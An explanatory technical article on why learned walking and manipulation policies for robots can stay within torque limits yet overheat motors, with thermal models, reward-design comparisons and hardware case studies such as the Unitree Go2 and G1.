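# How learned walking and manipulation policies can obey their limits and still strain robot hardware

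## Which hardware limits does training cover, and which does it leave out?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. In robotics, the controller is usually a neural network, called the *policy*, that turns sensor readings into joint commands. Engineers simulate thousands of copies of a robot in parallel, score each moment of movement with a formula called the reward, and adjust the network to increase its total reward. They then load the trained network onto a real robot, a step called *sim-to-real transfer*. Engineers train most learned walking controllers this way, along with many controllers for robot arms and hands.

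The reward mainly measures how well the robot does its task, such as walking at a set speed or lifting a cube. Engineers add a few terms and limits to protect the hardware, typically on joint torque (the turning force at a joint), joint speed and joint angle. These leave out much that matters for motors and gears, and the results include a robot dog that overheats in 19 minutes and broken knee gears in robot soccer. An *unpenalized quantity* is a physical quantity that matters for the hardware but appears in neither the reward nor the limits.

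### One control step

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained a walking policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal in under 20 minutes on a single graphics card. A lot of later work builds on their method. The policy runs 50 times a second. At each step it receives the body's velocity and tilt, the angle and speed of every joint, its own previous output, and 108 height measurements of the ground nearby. It outputs one number per joint, which sets that joint's target angle.

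A proportional-derivative (PD) controller then turns the target into a torque. *GS-Playground* (2026), which covers a robot dog and a humanoid, has the usual formula:

$$\tau = k_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q$ is the joint's actual angle and $\dot q$ is its speed. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint toward the target, and the second acts like a damper. With a spring constant of 40 N·m per radian, a target a quarter of a radian ahead of a motionless joint produces 10 N·m. The policy therefore controls torque only indirectly, through the target angle. It pushes on the ground by setting a target position that the ground prevents the leg from reaching.

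The simulator takes the torques, computes the resulting motion over 0.005 seconds, and repeats this four times before the policy acts again. (For ANYmal, whose motors drive the joints through springs, Rudin and colleagues replaced the PD formula in simulation with a small neural network fitted to the real actuators.) The reward is calculated only after these steps. The open-source training framework *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) follows the same order: apply the action, run the physics sub-steps, check whether the episode should end, and compute the reward. As a result, a force that spikes and fades between two reward calculations does not affect the reward unless a sensor stores its recent history, which mjlab's contact sensor can do.

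The real robot runs the same loop, with motors in place of the simulator and no reward. Rudin and colleagues sent the target angles to the motors without extra filtering or constraint checks, so any protection had to come from the training or the motor electronics.

### A typical walking reward

Rudin and colleagues used a reward with nine terms. They multiplied each weight below by the length of the time step, so the listed weights are rates per second.

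| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Matching the commanded forward and sideways velocity | +1 |
| Matching the commanded turning rate | +0.5 |
| Time each foot spends in the air, counted from 0.5 s | +2 |
| Vertical body velocity, squared | −4 |
| Roll and pitch rates, squared | −0.05 |
| Joint accelerations and speeds, squared | −0.001 |
| Joint torques, squared and summed | −0.00002 |
| Change in the target angles, squared | −0.25 |
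| Number of collisions (knees, shanks, or a foot against a vertical surface) | −0.001 |

The negative terms are *penalties*, and the policy may incur one if it gains more reward elsewhere. With these weights, twelve joints each producing 20 N·m lower the reward by about 0.1 per second. The velocity term is $\exp(-\text{error}^2/0.25)$, so cutting the tracking error from 0.2 to 0.1 m/s raises it by about 0.11. A policy that needed all that torque to track slightly better would still increase its total reward.

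The table has no torque limit, only a mild penalty on torque. It also has no terms for temperature, footfall force or foot slip. Slip terms have become common elsewhere. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) includes one, as does *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), which also includes a term for joint angles beyond 90% of their range. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2026) penalizes joint acceleration and jerky commands but not torque.

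### Penalty, clipping and constraint

Suppose a joint has a peak torque limit (the largest torque it may produce at any instant) of 40 N·m and its target angle calls for 45 N·m. Under the squared-torque penalty above, the joint produces 45 N·m and the reward drops by 0.04 per second.

*Isaac Lab* (2025), NVIDIA's account of its training simulator, describes a standard PD actuator that can clip the computed torque to a set limit before the physics engine receives it. If the actuator computes 45 N·m and the limit is 40, the joint gets 40, and clipping by itself subtracts nothing from the reward. Some motor models lower the limit as the joint speeds up. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) uses a limit that is constant at low speed, then falls linearly to zero at the motor's top speed. Clipping ensures that a policy obeys the peak torque limit in simulation, even if it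 holds a joint at that limit for an hour, so compliance alone is weak evidence of how gently the policy moves.

A *constraint* is a bound that training must satisfy and that stays separate from the reward. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, applied to six four-legged robots and one biped:

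$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t R_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t C_{k,t}\Big]\le d_k\ \text{ for every } k$$

The goal is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward $R$ among those whose expected total of each cost $C_k$ is at most its threshold $d_k$. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later moments less weight. Extra reward is not supposed to make up for exceeding a threshold, but training algorithms vary in how well they enforce this.

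The bound applies to an expectation, so individual moments can still exceed the limit. Kim and colleagues gave each joint outside its torque range a cost of one divided by the number of joints. On a twelve-joint robot, if one joint spends 12% of its time over the limit and the other eleven stay within range, the average cost is 0.01. They set the permitted level to a small number rather than zero because zero is hard to reach with a policy that acts partly at random during training. For quantities that cannot sensibly be zero at every step, such as foot speed on slippery ground, they bounded the average instead.

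### What wears out or breaks

Electric motors fail when they overheat. Current through the copper windings warms them roughly in proportion to the square of the torque, and in a tightly packed leg the heat escapes slowly. According to *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026), the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog, stops when any one motor reaches around 86 °C, an event known as *thermal shutdown*. Shutdown is the milder outcome, because sustained overheating can damage the hardware itself (*Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, 2026).

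Gears carry the motor's torque and the shock that travels up the leg when a foot lands. A cap on commanded torque does not limit that shock. The measure of this shock at the foot is the *ground reaction force*, the contact force between foot and ground, which can spike on landing. If the foot slides while bearing weight, the sole wears down and the robot may lose its footing. The usual measure of slip is *contact velocity*, the speed of the foot along the ground during contact.

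Motor vibration comes from commands that change abruptly from one step to the next. Kim and colleagues used very few reward terms but kept one for smoothness because they considered it crucial for preventing this vibration on real robots.

For hands and arms, grip force matters most. It can damage the object as well as the fingers, and it is hard to predict from simulation. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), on force-based grasping, lists play between gear teeth, static friction and an imprecise relation between current and torque among the effects that simulators simplify or omit. As a result, the same command produces a different force on the real hand than in simulation.

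### Three ways a quantity escapes

**Training leaves out limits that the simulator does not model.** The main examples are temperature and wear. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the differences between simulated and real robots, notes that simulators do not typically capture how wear changes stiffness, backlash and vibration, and that they often overlook or simplify thermal effects. Even a fairly detailed motor model may leave out heat. The DC motor model in *Isaac Lab* reproduces the fall in available torque at high speed but not the motor's electro-mechanical dynamics.

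Engineers often try to close the gap between simulation and reality by randomly varying conditions in the simulation, as Rudin and colleagues did with ground friction, sensor noise and shoves to the robot's body. This prepares a policy for a range of values of the quantities the simulator models, but not for quantities it leaves out.

**The simulator computes some quantities that the reward and constraints leave out.** Contact force is the clearest example, because the physics engine must compute it to keep the foot from sinking through the floor. The contact sensor in *Isaac Lab* reports ground reaction forces for walking and grasping forces for manipulation, but whoever writes the reward decides whether to use them. mjlab's *Rewards* documentation page lists eleven ready-made functions shared across tasks, covering torque, speed, acceleration, jitter, joint limits, power and posture among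 others, and none of them scores contact force. Individual tasks can add their own terms, as mjlab's walking task does for slip. Menlo, which develops a humanoid, penalizes unstable foot strikes. Kim and colleagues gave the policy the impulse of each foot contact during training as information about its surroundings, but neither their reward nor their costs limited it.

**The reward uses the wrong statistic.** In these cases, the reward includes the right physical variable, but in a form that doesn't match how the damage happens. A peak limit, for example, ignores duration. Suppose a motor with a 40 N·m limit holds a steady 30 N·m, while an identical motor runs at 40 N·m for a tenth of the time and 5 N·m for the rest. Only the second motor reaches the limit, but the first produces about five times as much heat, because heating depends on *RMS torque*, the square root of the time-averaged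 squared torque.

Sums over joints have a similar flaw. In *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots*, Lee, Bjelonic and colleagues (2024) trained their policies to minimize the sum of squared torques, which they relate directly to heat loss. This helps save energy but doesn't limit the heat in any one motor. Twelve joints at 20 N·m give almost the same sum as one joint at 69 N·m with eleven idle, where a single motor takes all the heat. Since one hot motor is enough to stop the robot, Ségas and colleagues treat overheating as a problem of distribution, judged by the hottest joint rather than the total.

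Lee and colleagues also minimized mechanical power per unit of weight and speed, which fails to account for heat in another way. Mechanical power is torque times joint speed, so it is zero for a knee that holds up the body without moving, even though the motor's windings keep warming.

### Why 20-second episodes hide slow damage

Training runs in episodes, and the simulator resets the robot after each one. Rudin and colleagues capped episodes at 20 seconds, and Qian and colleagues used the same length. The humanoid walking task in *UniLab* (2026) also has a 20-second maximum, or 1,000 steps at 50 control steps a second.

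Learning depends mainly on an even shorter stretch of time. For the policy they tested, Rudin and colleagues updated the network after every 24 steps per robot, about half a second of movement. A second network, the critic, estimates the reward still to come, so the calculation can include rewards beyond the end of an episode. But the discount factor gives later rewards less weight. At 0.99 per step, a common setting, a reward 20 seconds away has about 0.00004 times the weight of an immediate one.

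Motor temperature changes slowly compared with the length of a training episode. Ségas and colleagues calculate that 10 extra watts of heating in a Go2 motor raise its temperature by about half a degree over 20 seconds, and by about a hundredth of a degree over a half-second update. The same 10 watts raise its *thermal asymptote*, the temperature at which it would settle if the gait continued indefinitely, by roughly 20 degrees. Adding temperature to the simulator is therefore not enough, because a gait that will eventually trip the cut-off looks almost identical within an episode to one that never will. Qian and colleagues ran into the same problem with cooling, since a motor that starts an episode hot cannot cool much before the episode ends.

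Resets make this worse. Nineteen minutes of walking is as long as 57 full training episodes, but the simulator returns the robot to a starting state after each one. This also clears any heat or wear the simulator might track, unless the engineers deliberately start some episodes with hot or worn parts. Gear wear builds up over far longer than 19 minutes.

Hard landings, sliding feet and excessive grip, by contrast, show up within a fraction of a second and many times per episode, so a 20-second episode is long enough to penalize them if the reward includes a term for them.

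## Why can a motor overheat while its torque stays within the limit?

A torque limit applies to each instant separately, but a motor's temperature depends on what the motor has done over roughly the last hour. A robot can therefore stay within its torque limits at every instant and still shut down from heat.

### How one motor heats and cools

A motor's windings turn current into heat at a rate equal to the current squared times the electrical resistance, which is called Joule heating. Because torque is roughly proportional to current, doubling the torque quadruples the heat. Qian and colleagues model a single motor with one energy balance, which in terms of torque reads:

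$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = k\,\tau^2 - g\,(T - T_{\text{air}})$$

Here $T$ is the motor's temperature and $C$ is its heat capacity, the energy needed to warm it by one degree. The coefficient $k$ converts squared torque into watts of heat, and $g$ is the cooling in watts for each degree the motor is hotter than the surrounding air.

Cooling grows as the motor warms, so the temperature levels off once heat leaves as fast as it arrives. That level is the thermal asymptote:

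$$T_\infty = T_{\text{air}} + \frac{k\,\tau_{\text{rms}}^2}{g}$$

The motor's temperature approaches its steady-state value exponentially, with a time constant of $C/g$. It has covered 63% of the temperature difference after one time constant and 95% after three.

The formula uses RMS torque because a walking robot's torques change many times a second, far faster than the metal can warm or cool, so only the average of the squared torque matters. Qian and colleagues update their simulated motor temperatures 50 times a second but the joint torques 200 times a second, and they feed the thermal model the RMS of the torques between temperature updates. Ségas and colleagues calculate that the thermal inertia of the Go2's motors reduces any fluctuation faster than once a second by a factor of more than 2,000.

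### Heat from neighboring motors

The motors in a robot's leg sit close together, so a motor also gains or loses heat through the parts it touches. Qian and colleagues add a term for each neighbor:

$$C_i\,\frac{dT_i}{dt} = k\,\tau_i^2 + Q_i - \sum_j g_{ij}\,(T_i - T_j)$$

The sum runs over everything in thermal contact with motor $i$, including the air, and $Q_i$ covers friction and the motor's electronics. Heat flows from hot to cold, so a working motor can warm an idle one beside it.

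Heat transfer between neighboring motors matters a lot on the Go2. The calf motor, which drives the knee, sits beside the thigh motor, and Ségas and colleagues found that 0.335 watts of heat pass between the two for every degree of temperature difference. That is more than the thigh motor loses to the air at walking speed. If the calf motor is 20 degrees hotter, it transfers 6.7 watts to the thigh motor. When the researchers removed this heat transfer from their model, its temperature predictions became much worse.

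A motor's position also affects how well it cools. The hip motors sit deep in the torso and lose heat to still air less than half as easily as the thigh motors. The rear legs get less cooling from forward motion than the front legs because they walk in the front legs' wake.

### A thigh motor at 6 N·m

Ségas and colleagues fitted a 22-parameter thermal model to two long runs of one Go2 robot. On 21 further runs, some with a second robot, the model predicted motor temperatures to within 1 °C on average. Their published parameters are enough for a worked example.

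For example, a front thigh motor might have an RMS torque of 6 N·m while the robot walks at 1 m/s in a 26 °C room. We assume for now that its neighbors are equally hot, so no heat flows between them.

- **Heating:** $k$ is 0.494 watts per squared newton-meter, so the motor produces 0.494 × 36 ≈ 17.8 W.
- **Cooling:** the motor loses 0.18 W per degree in still air, and walking at 1 m/s raises this by half, to 0.27.
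- **Asymptote:** 17.8 / 0.27 ≈ 66 degrees above the room, or 92 °C, which is above the Go2's 86 °C cut-off.
- **Speed of warming:** the heat capacity is 421 joules per degree, so a motor that starts at room temperature warms by about 0.8 degrees in 20 seconds. The time constant is 26 minutes, and the motor reaches 86 °C after roughly an hour.

Unitree's published simulation model of the Go2 sets the thigh joint's peak torque limit at 23.7 N·m. A steady 6 N·m is about a quarter of that, so a check against that limit would never flag it.

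The example leaves out several things, most of which make the motor hotter. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree, so the same torque produces 24% more heat at 86 °C than at 25 °C. Accounting for this alone raises the motor's eventual steady temperature from 66 to about 89 degrees above room temperature. The motor's electronics add another 1.9 W of heat whether or not it moves, and friction adds about a quarter of a watt for each radian per second of joint speed.

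Some heat also escapes into the torso, which lowers the motor's temperature. When the calculation includes the resistance correction, the electronics and a torso at room temperature, the front thigh motor settles at about 100 °C. The rear-left thigh motor's thermal link to the torso is more than three times as strong, and the same calculation gives about 77 °C, or a few degrees more once the torso warms up. Two motors of the same type, at the same torque and under the same limit, can therefore settle at different temperatures, one above the cut-off and one below it.

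### Steady loads and short bursts

Suppose the thigh motor produces 19 N·m for a tenth of the time and nothing for the rest. Its average squared torque is 0.1 × 361 ≈ 36, the same as for a steady 6 N·m, so it heats up just as much. A peak limit of 15 N·m would allow the steady load but not the bursts. The table uses the example without the corrections.

| Load on the thigh joint | Average heat | Result in a 26 °C room | Within a 15 N·m limit? |
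|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 4 N·m | 7.9 W | Settles at 55 °C | Yes |
| Steady 6 N·m | 17.8 W | Shuts down after about an hour | Yes |
| 19 N·m for a tenth of the time | 17.8 W | Shuts down after about an hour | No |
| Steady 19 N·m | 178 W | Shuts down after about 2.5 minutes | No |

All four loads are within the Go2's actual limit of 23.7 N·m. To prevent overheating with a peak limit alone, an engineer would have to set it at the torque the motor can hold indefinitely, about 5.7 N·m in this example. That would take away three quarters of the joint's strength and rule out brief efforts, on stairs or after a stumble, that do little thermal harm.

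Some hardware specifications give a time limit for each torque. *RAIPAL* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) rates the upper-arm motors of its humanoid arm at 56 N·m for 30 minutes and 180 N·m for 26 seconds. The higher torque is 3.2 times the lower one and produces heat about ten times as fast, but the permitted time is about 70 times shorter. The time shrinks more than the heating rises because much of the heat escapes over half an hour at 56 N·m, while very little can escape in 26 seconds. A simulator that only clips this motor's torque at 180 N·m enforces the peak torque but not the 26-second limit.

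### Knee motors on the Open Ant

The Open Ant is a small four-legged robot for reinforcement learning research, about 15 cm across the body. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues built a standard version and a cheaper, lighter one (*The Open Ant*, 2026). They trained walking policies directly on the hardware of both versions, rewarding only progress. The software limited the joint angles, and the motors capped the torque.

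On the lighter version, the knee motors repeatedly gave overheating warnings in early experiments. The designers' own estimate of the load explains why. With two legs on the ground, the torque at each knee is

$$\tau = \frac{m g}{2}\,L\sin\theta$$

where $m$ is the robot's mass, $g$ is here the acceleration of gravity, $L$ is the length of the lower leg and $\theta$ is its angle from vertical. For a 0.98 kg robot with its legs at 45°, this comes to 0.54 N·m. The motor's maximum is 1.4 N·m, so the load is well under half the peak. But the motor's nominal torque, which it can sustain, is only 0.28 N·m. Even if each leg carries weight only half the time, the RMS torque is 0.38 N·m, still too much for continuous use.

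In a deliberately harsh test, Lupu and colleagues stalled the robot's joints under a heavy load, commanded a constant downward torque, and recorded temperatures for an hour. One of the lighter version's knee motors reached its 72 °C cut-off and shut down after about 30 minutes. The standard version's stronger motors, which have an 80 °C cut-off, kept working despite temperature spikes, and adding heat sinks kept them below the cut-off. Heat sinks barely helped the lighter version's cheaper motors, probably because their plastic housings insulate them.

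The stall test is weak evidence of how soon a walking robot would stop. The lighter version completed five learning trials of 80 minutes each, with pauses to untangle its cables. The warnings and the torque estimate are better evidence that ordinary walking overloaded the motors thermally while they ran far below their peak torque.

### FALCON: over 3 kg in simulation, about 2 kg on the robot

The clearest comparison between simulation and hardware is in *FALCON*, by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025). They trained humanoids to carry loads, pull carts and open doors, with one policy for the legs and another for the arms. During training, the simulator applied forces to the robot's hands and increased those forces as the policies improved.

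The training took torque limits seriously, partly because the wrists of the Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 m tall, are weak. Before applying a force $f$ to a hand, the researchers calculated whether every arm joint could resist it:

$$-\tau_{\text{lim}} \le \tau_g + J^{\top} f \le \tau_{\text{lim}}$$

Here $\tau_g$ is the torque that holds the arm up against gravity, and $J^{\top}$, which depends on the arm's posture, converts a force at the hand into torques at the joints. The researchers then kept the simulated forces within the resulting bounds. When they ignored the limits in choosing forces, training stalled at 60% of the intended force, and the arms' tracking error under the largest test forces was 0.61, compared with 0.36 for the torque-aware method.

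Zhang and colleagues then tested the policy in the MuJoCo simulator, which clipped each torque to its joint's limit but did not model heat. The simulated robot carried more than 3 kg per arm while commanded to walk at 1 m/s. On the real G1, sustained high torque quickly overheated the motors, particularly at the wrists, which limited payloads to about 2 kg per arm in the default posture. If the payload accounts for most of the wrist torque, 3 kg heats a wrist motor 2.25 times as much as 2 kg.

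Clipping guaranteed that torques stayed within the limit in the simulator, but the paper does not report wrist torques from the real robot, so compliance there is an inference. The 2 kg figure is less surprising given the robot's published load ratings than it is from the simulation alone. The *Unitree G1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, the robot's German distributor, lists a maximum arm load of about 2 kg for the standard model and 3 kg for the education model. According to the manual, the maximum varies greatly with posture, and no duration is given for either figure.

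Pulling a cart caused less overheating, although it required up to 100 N, five times the weight of a 2 kg payload. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the cart needing high torque only in short bursts. The equations above support this explanation, but the direction of the force probably helped as well. A horizontal pull along an outstretched arm puts less torque on the wrist than the same force pushing down on the hand.

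### Other humanoids

Several other teams have had the same problem with the G1. In *TWIST* (2025), a learned policy makes the robot copy the movements of a person in a motion-capture suit. The policy's reward includes penalties for jitter and foot slip. The motors still tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous operation, and the team had to pause between tests to let them cool. Most of the system's failures came from hardware problems like this.

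Crouching was especially bad, which fits the Open Ant formula. A leg segment tilted 45° from vertical needs about twice the torque of one tilted 20° to hold the same weight, so it produces about four times the heat. The robot can hold a crouch indefinitely without exceeding a torque limit.

Fast movement also heats motors. *ASAP* (2025), which trained G1s to perform agile whole-body motions, reports overheating and hardware failures during data collection, with two robots partly broken. It doesn't distinguish heat damage from impact damage. The neck motor of Disney's walking Olaf character heated up much faster, reaching 100 °C within 40 seconds under a policy trained without a thermal reward, according to *Olaf* (2025).

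*Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026) roughly estimates the gap between peak and sustainable torque. Its humanoid swings hand over hand from bars, which keeps the shoulders and elbows near their torque limit for several swings. The developers track heat with a running total that rises with torque and decays over time, using parameters estimated from real failures. In their model, the sustainable load is only 8 N·m, one fifth of the 40 N·m stall torque, and the total eventually reaches its maximum under any higher load that is held. This model is cruder than the energy balance because it uses torque rather than squared torque.

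Motors can also overheat without a learned policy. *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026) describes two G1s that knelt with their shins strapped down while human operators moved the robots' arms through a geometric solver. The team still fitted liquid-cooled 50 W coolers to limit heating in the shoulder motors. Motors also overheated during long remote-control sessions in *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (2026). Ségas and colleagues found that a Go2 walking under Unitree's own controller, with no payload, shuts down after about two hours in a 27 °C room.

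*Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) compares a learned policy with the manufacturer's routine for getting a G1 up from the ground. The manufacturer's routine pushes with the arms and heats their motors much more than the learned policy does. The policy relies on the legs, whose torque limit is more than three times as high. The policy also finishes in about 6 seconds, compared with 11 for the routine.

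### What happens at thermal shutdown

The damage depends on how much of the robot stops and what it is doing when that happens. In the mildest case, one joint stops. Engineered Arts, a maker of humanoid robots, estimates motor temperatures with a thermal model and warns in its documentation that reaching the model's limit can prevent a joint from moving.

One overheated motor may shut down a whole limb. In a forum post, *[Unitree G1 Edu] G1's hardware malfunctioning, mostly on arms*, a lab that runs learned policies on a G1 reports that an overheated-winding error at one wrist often switches off the entire arm. The arms had hit the ground, other objects and the robot itself, so a damaged joint may be the original cause.

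For a legged robot, the worst case is losing the use of its legs, as happens to the Go2. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the wheeled version shuts down at about 85 °C. A humanoid has further to fall than a four-legged robot and cannot balance without active motors. According to MYBOTSHOP's manual, when an operator puts the G1 humanoid into damping mode, in which the motors only resist movement, the robot loses its balance and sinks slowly to the ground. The manual doesn't specify whether overheating triggers this mode, and a sudden loss of torque would cause a harder fall.

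The risk that motors will overheat and cause a fall can rule out a task. At the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest, the team behind the four-legged robot Momaro skipped the stairs in its first run, although it had 26 minutes available. According to *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), standing on the stairs with one leg lifted strained the motors so much that any delay by the remote operators would have caused the motors to overheat and the robot to fall.

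A robot that acts before the cut-off can avoid this. When NASA's humanoid Valkyrie balanced on one leg, that leg heated up in under two minutes. *Thermal Recovery of Multi-Limbed Robots with Electric Actuators* (2019) describes a routine that shifted the robot's weight to the other leg once a motor reached a warning level of 75 °C. The hot leg cooled faster with no weight on it than when the robot stood on both legs.

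A motor cools slowly after a shutdown for the same reason that it heats slowly. In *[Unitree Go1] Thermal shutdown*, the owner of a Go1 robot dog, posting as Lasca, describes several shutdowns on walks with a payload of 1.5 to 2 kg, one of them at only 18 °C outside. Each time, the robot could not stand up again until Lasca switched it off and let it cool for 15 to 30 minutes. The manufacturer suspected the rear-right calf motor and an off-center load.

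Even after that wait, a motor has not cooled to its starting temperature. With the Go2 parameters and no heat flow to its neighbors or the torso, a motor that stops at 86 °C in a 26 °C room is still at about 62 °C after 20 minutes. If it then returns to 6 N·m, it shuts down again after about 42 minutes instead of an hour.

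## How can training take motor heat into account?

A policy learns very little from a penalty on simulated motor temperature. A leg motor warms by only a small fraction of a degree in the few seconds that count most in training, while its starting temperature can differ by tens of degrees between episodes. The penalty therefore depends mostly on the starting temperature, which the policy cannot influence.

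The other difficulty is that the robot stops when its hottest motor reaches its cut-off temperature, even if the others are cool. The methods below differ mainly in how they handle these two difficulties.

### Total heat and the hottest joint

Suppose two joints share a load, and their torques $a$ and $b$ must satisfy $2a + b = 10$. The first joint has better leverage, so each newton-meter there contributes twice as much. Assume that the motors and their cooling are identical, and that heat is proportional to squared torque.

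Total heating is lowest when $a = 4$ and $b = 2$. The squares are then 16 and 4, for a total of 20. If the joints share the torque equally at 3.33 each, both squares are 11.1 and the total is 22.2. Equal sharing raises total heating by 11% but cuts the hottest joint's heating by 31%, and no other split heats the hottest joint less.

A penalty on the sum of squared torques is lowest at the 4-and-2 split. Increasing the penalty's weight may push the policy toward a gait that needs less torque overall, but for any given load, the split with the lowest penalty still puts four times as much heat in the first joint as in the second.

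The same trade-off appeared on real hardware with the wheeled Go2-W. Matsuzawa and colleagues compared the manufacturer's controller with a learned policy for flat ground. Under the manufacturer's controller, the robot rolls forward with its wheels on the ground, and its legs gradually spread outward. Friction keeps the wheels from sliding back in, so the load on the hip motors grows. The learned policy lifts each foot about every half second, which lets the hips return to their original angle. The table gives the average squared torque per motor, in squared newton-meters, as estimated by the motor controllers.

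| Controller | Hip | Thigh | Calf | Wheel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's | 20.5 | 2.7 | 16.7 | 0.4 | 40.3 |
| Learned policy | 7.8 | 17.7 | 19.7 | 1.1 | 46.3 |

The total rose by 15%, while the hip figure fell by more than 60%. When the robot walked at 1 m/s in surroundings of about 28 °C, a motor reached 84 °C under the manufacturer's controller, which shut down after 34 minutes. Under the learned policy, the hottest motor's temperature leveled off near 60 °C, and the robot was still walking after 51 minutes.

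The researchers achieved this without including temperature in training. They penalized uneven torque between the four legs and abrupt changes of direction in the commands more heavily than they did for their rough-terrain policy. When they lowered both penalties to the rough-terrain settings, all three of their test policies learned to roll instead. When they lowered only the penalty on uneven torque, the foot-lifting remained, so the new gait did not depend on the heavier penalty. The reward for this policy had no term for exceeding torque limits, and the paper reports average squared torques, not whether any joint exceeded its limit. The manufacturer's controller also differs from the learned policy in unknown ways, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of any one reward term.

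The table also shows why equal torque isn't quite the right goal. The thigh motors under the learned policy worked almost as hard as the hip motors that had overheated, yet they stayed much cooler. The researchers attribute this to the hip motors' position inside the body, where they cool poorly. Training therefore has to account for cooling to identify which joint can take more load.

### Penalties on the joints that overheat

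The simplest approach is to measure which joint gets hottest and penalize its squared torque more heavily. Inami, Sato and colleagues (2026) did this in *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* for a Unitree G1 that ran 100 m, 400 m and 1,500 m races. In early runs, the robot's motors overheated and cut out after about 50 m, and it fell.

The hottest joint was the hip pitch, which swings the leg forward and back. The team penalized its squared torque and added penalties at the knees, ankles and another hip joint so that the load would not move there. The sprint policy's hip penalty had a fifth of the base weight used in the endurance policy, and the team reduced it further at high speed. The hip torque had also hit its maximum in simulation, and the team reduced this problem by adding reference motions from human runners. They left temperature out of the reward because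 motor heating is hard to simulate.

The robot finished the 1,500 m in under eight minutes. The electronics that drive its motors peaked at 119 °C, 11 degrees below the cut-off. In the 100 m, the same electronics went from 52 to 120 °C in 22 seconds, and a separate program then began to slow the robot down. The team had also fitted heat-dissipation plates. They did not test the robot with each measure removed in turn, because a fall could have damaged it, so it is unknown how much the torque penalty contributed.

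Another option is to replace temperature with a stand-in that changes quickly. *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, the work on swinging from bars, uses a running total of torque that ranges from 0 to 1. The total rises with a time constant of one second and falls with a time constant of five seconds. At full stall torque, it goes from 0 to 1 in about 1.1 seconds, well within an episode. The reward penalizes arm joints whose total exceeds 0.8, a level that any steady torque above 6.4 N·m eventually reaches.

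The total is used only in training, so the policy on the robot doesn't receive it. The humanoid completed 14 of 15 trials, but the paper doesn't report motor temperatures or results for a policy trained without the heat penalty. The total reflects only recent effort, which suits a task with a few hard swings. But it is nearly the same for a five-second effort as for one that continues indefinitely, so it can't be used to estimate how long a motor could keep going.

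### Olaf: a limit on the rate of heating

The engineers behind *Olaf* gave the policy the temperatures of its neck motors and changed what the reward measures. They started from the requirement that the temperature $T$ stay below a maximum $T_{\max}$ and turned it into a limit on how fast $T$ may rise:

$$\dot T \le \gamma\,(T_{\max} - T)$$

This is a control barrier function condition, a standard tool for keeping a system inside a safe region. The closer the motor is to its maximum temperature, $T_{\max}$, the more slowly it may warm. For Olaf, $T_{\max}$ is 80 °C and $\gamma$ is 0.312 per second. At 75 °C, the motor may warm by at most 1.6 °C per second. At 80 °C it may not warm at all, and at 85 °C it must cool by at least 1.6 °C per second. The engineers chose $\gamma$ so that a motor at 85 °C could just meet the condition by producing no torque.

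The penalty is the amount by which the motor violates this condition. The heating rate changes immediately with squared torque, so an action that uses too much torque lowers the reward right away, even though the motor's temperature has barely changed.

In the test, Olaf looked upward and slowly turned its head. The baseline's reward penalized squared torque at the joints and movement too close to the joint-angle limits, but its neck motor still reached 100 °C within 40 seconds. With the thermal reward, the policy used less torque from the start and followed the motion almost as accurately. As the motor neared 80 °C, the policy brought the head closer to horizontal, which briefly took more torque but then required less. After an hour, the motor had settled at about 77 °C, and the joints were off their targets by 0.14 radians (8 degrees) on average.

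This is good evidence that a general torque penalty can miss one overworked motor and that a thermal reward can protect it. But the neck motor is an easier case than a walking robot's legs. Its fitted cooling rate implies a time constant of about 26 seconds, compared with 26 minutes for the Go2's thigh motor, so a 20-second episode would cover about half of the neck motor's warm-up. Olaf's thermal model also ignores heat flow between motors. It was still accurate enough for the neck, with an average error of 1.9 °C over ten minutes of new data.

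### A thermal model of the whole robot

Qian and colleagues applied the same condition to all twelve leg motors of a Unitree A1, an older robot dog than the Go2. Their simulator tracks the temperatures of the motors and the onboard computer, including the heat that flows between them. The reward adds up the violations:

$$r_{\text{heat}} = -2\sum_{i=1}^{12}\max\!\big(0,\ \dot T_i - \gamma\,(T_{\max} - T_i^{\text{clip}})\big)$$

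Here $T_{\max}$ is 60 °C and $\gamma$ is 0.35. The clipped temperature $T_i^{\text{clip}}$ is the motor's temperature, limited to the range 55 to 65 °C. Clipping reduces the effect of the starting temperature, which would otherwise dominate the penalty.

The motors of a simulated robot that started cold would never get near 60 °C in a 20-second episode, so Qian and colleagues started them at random temperatures up to 10 degrees above the limit. The range starts 25 degrees below the limit in the paper's table of settings, but 35 degrees below in its text. They also added steady pushes and off-center payloads of up to 4 kg, because the motors of an unloaded robot rarely overheat. The policy receives all twelve motor temperatures and can learn from the differences between hot and cool episodes.

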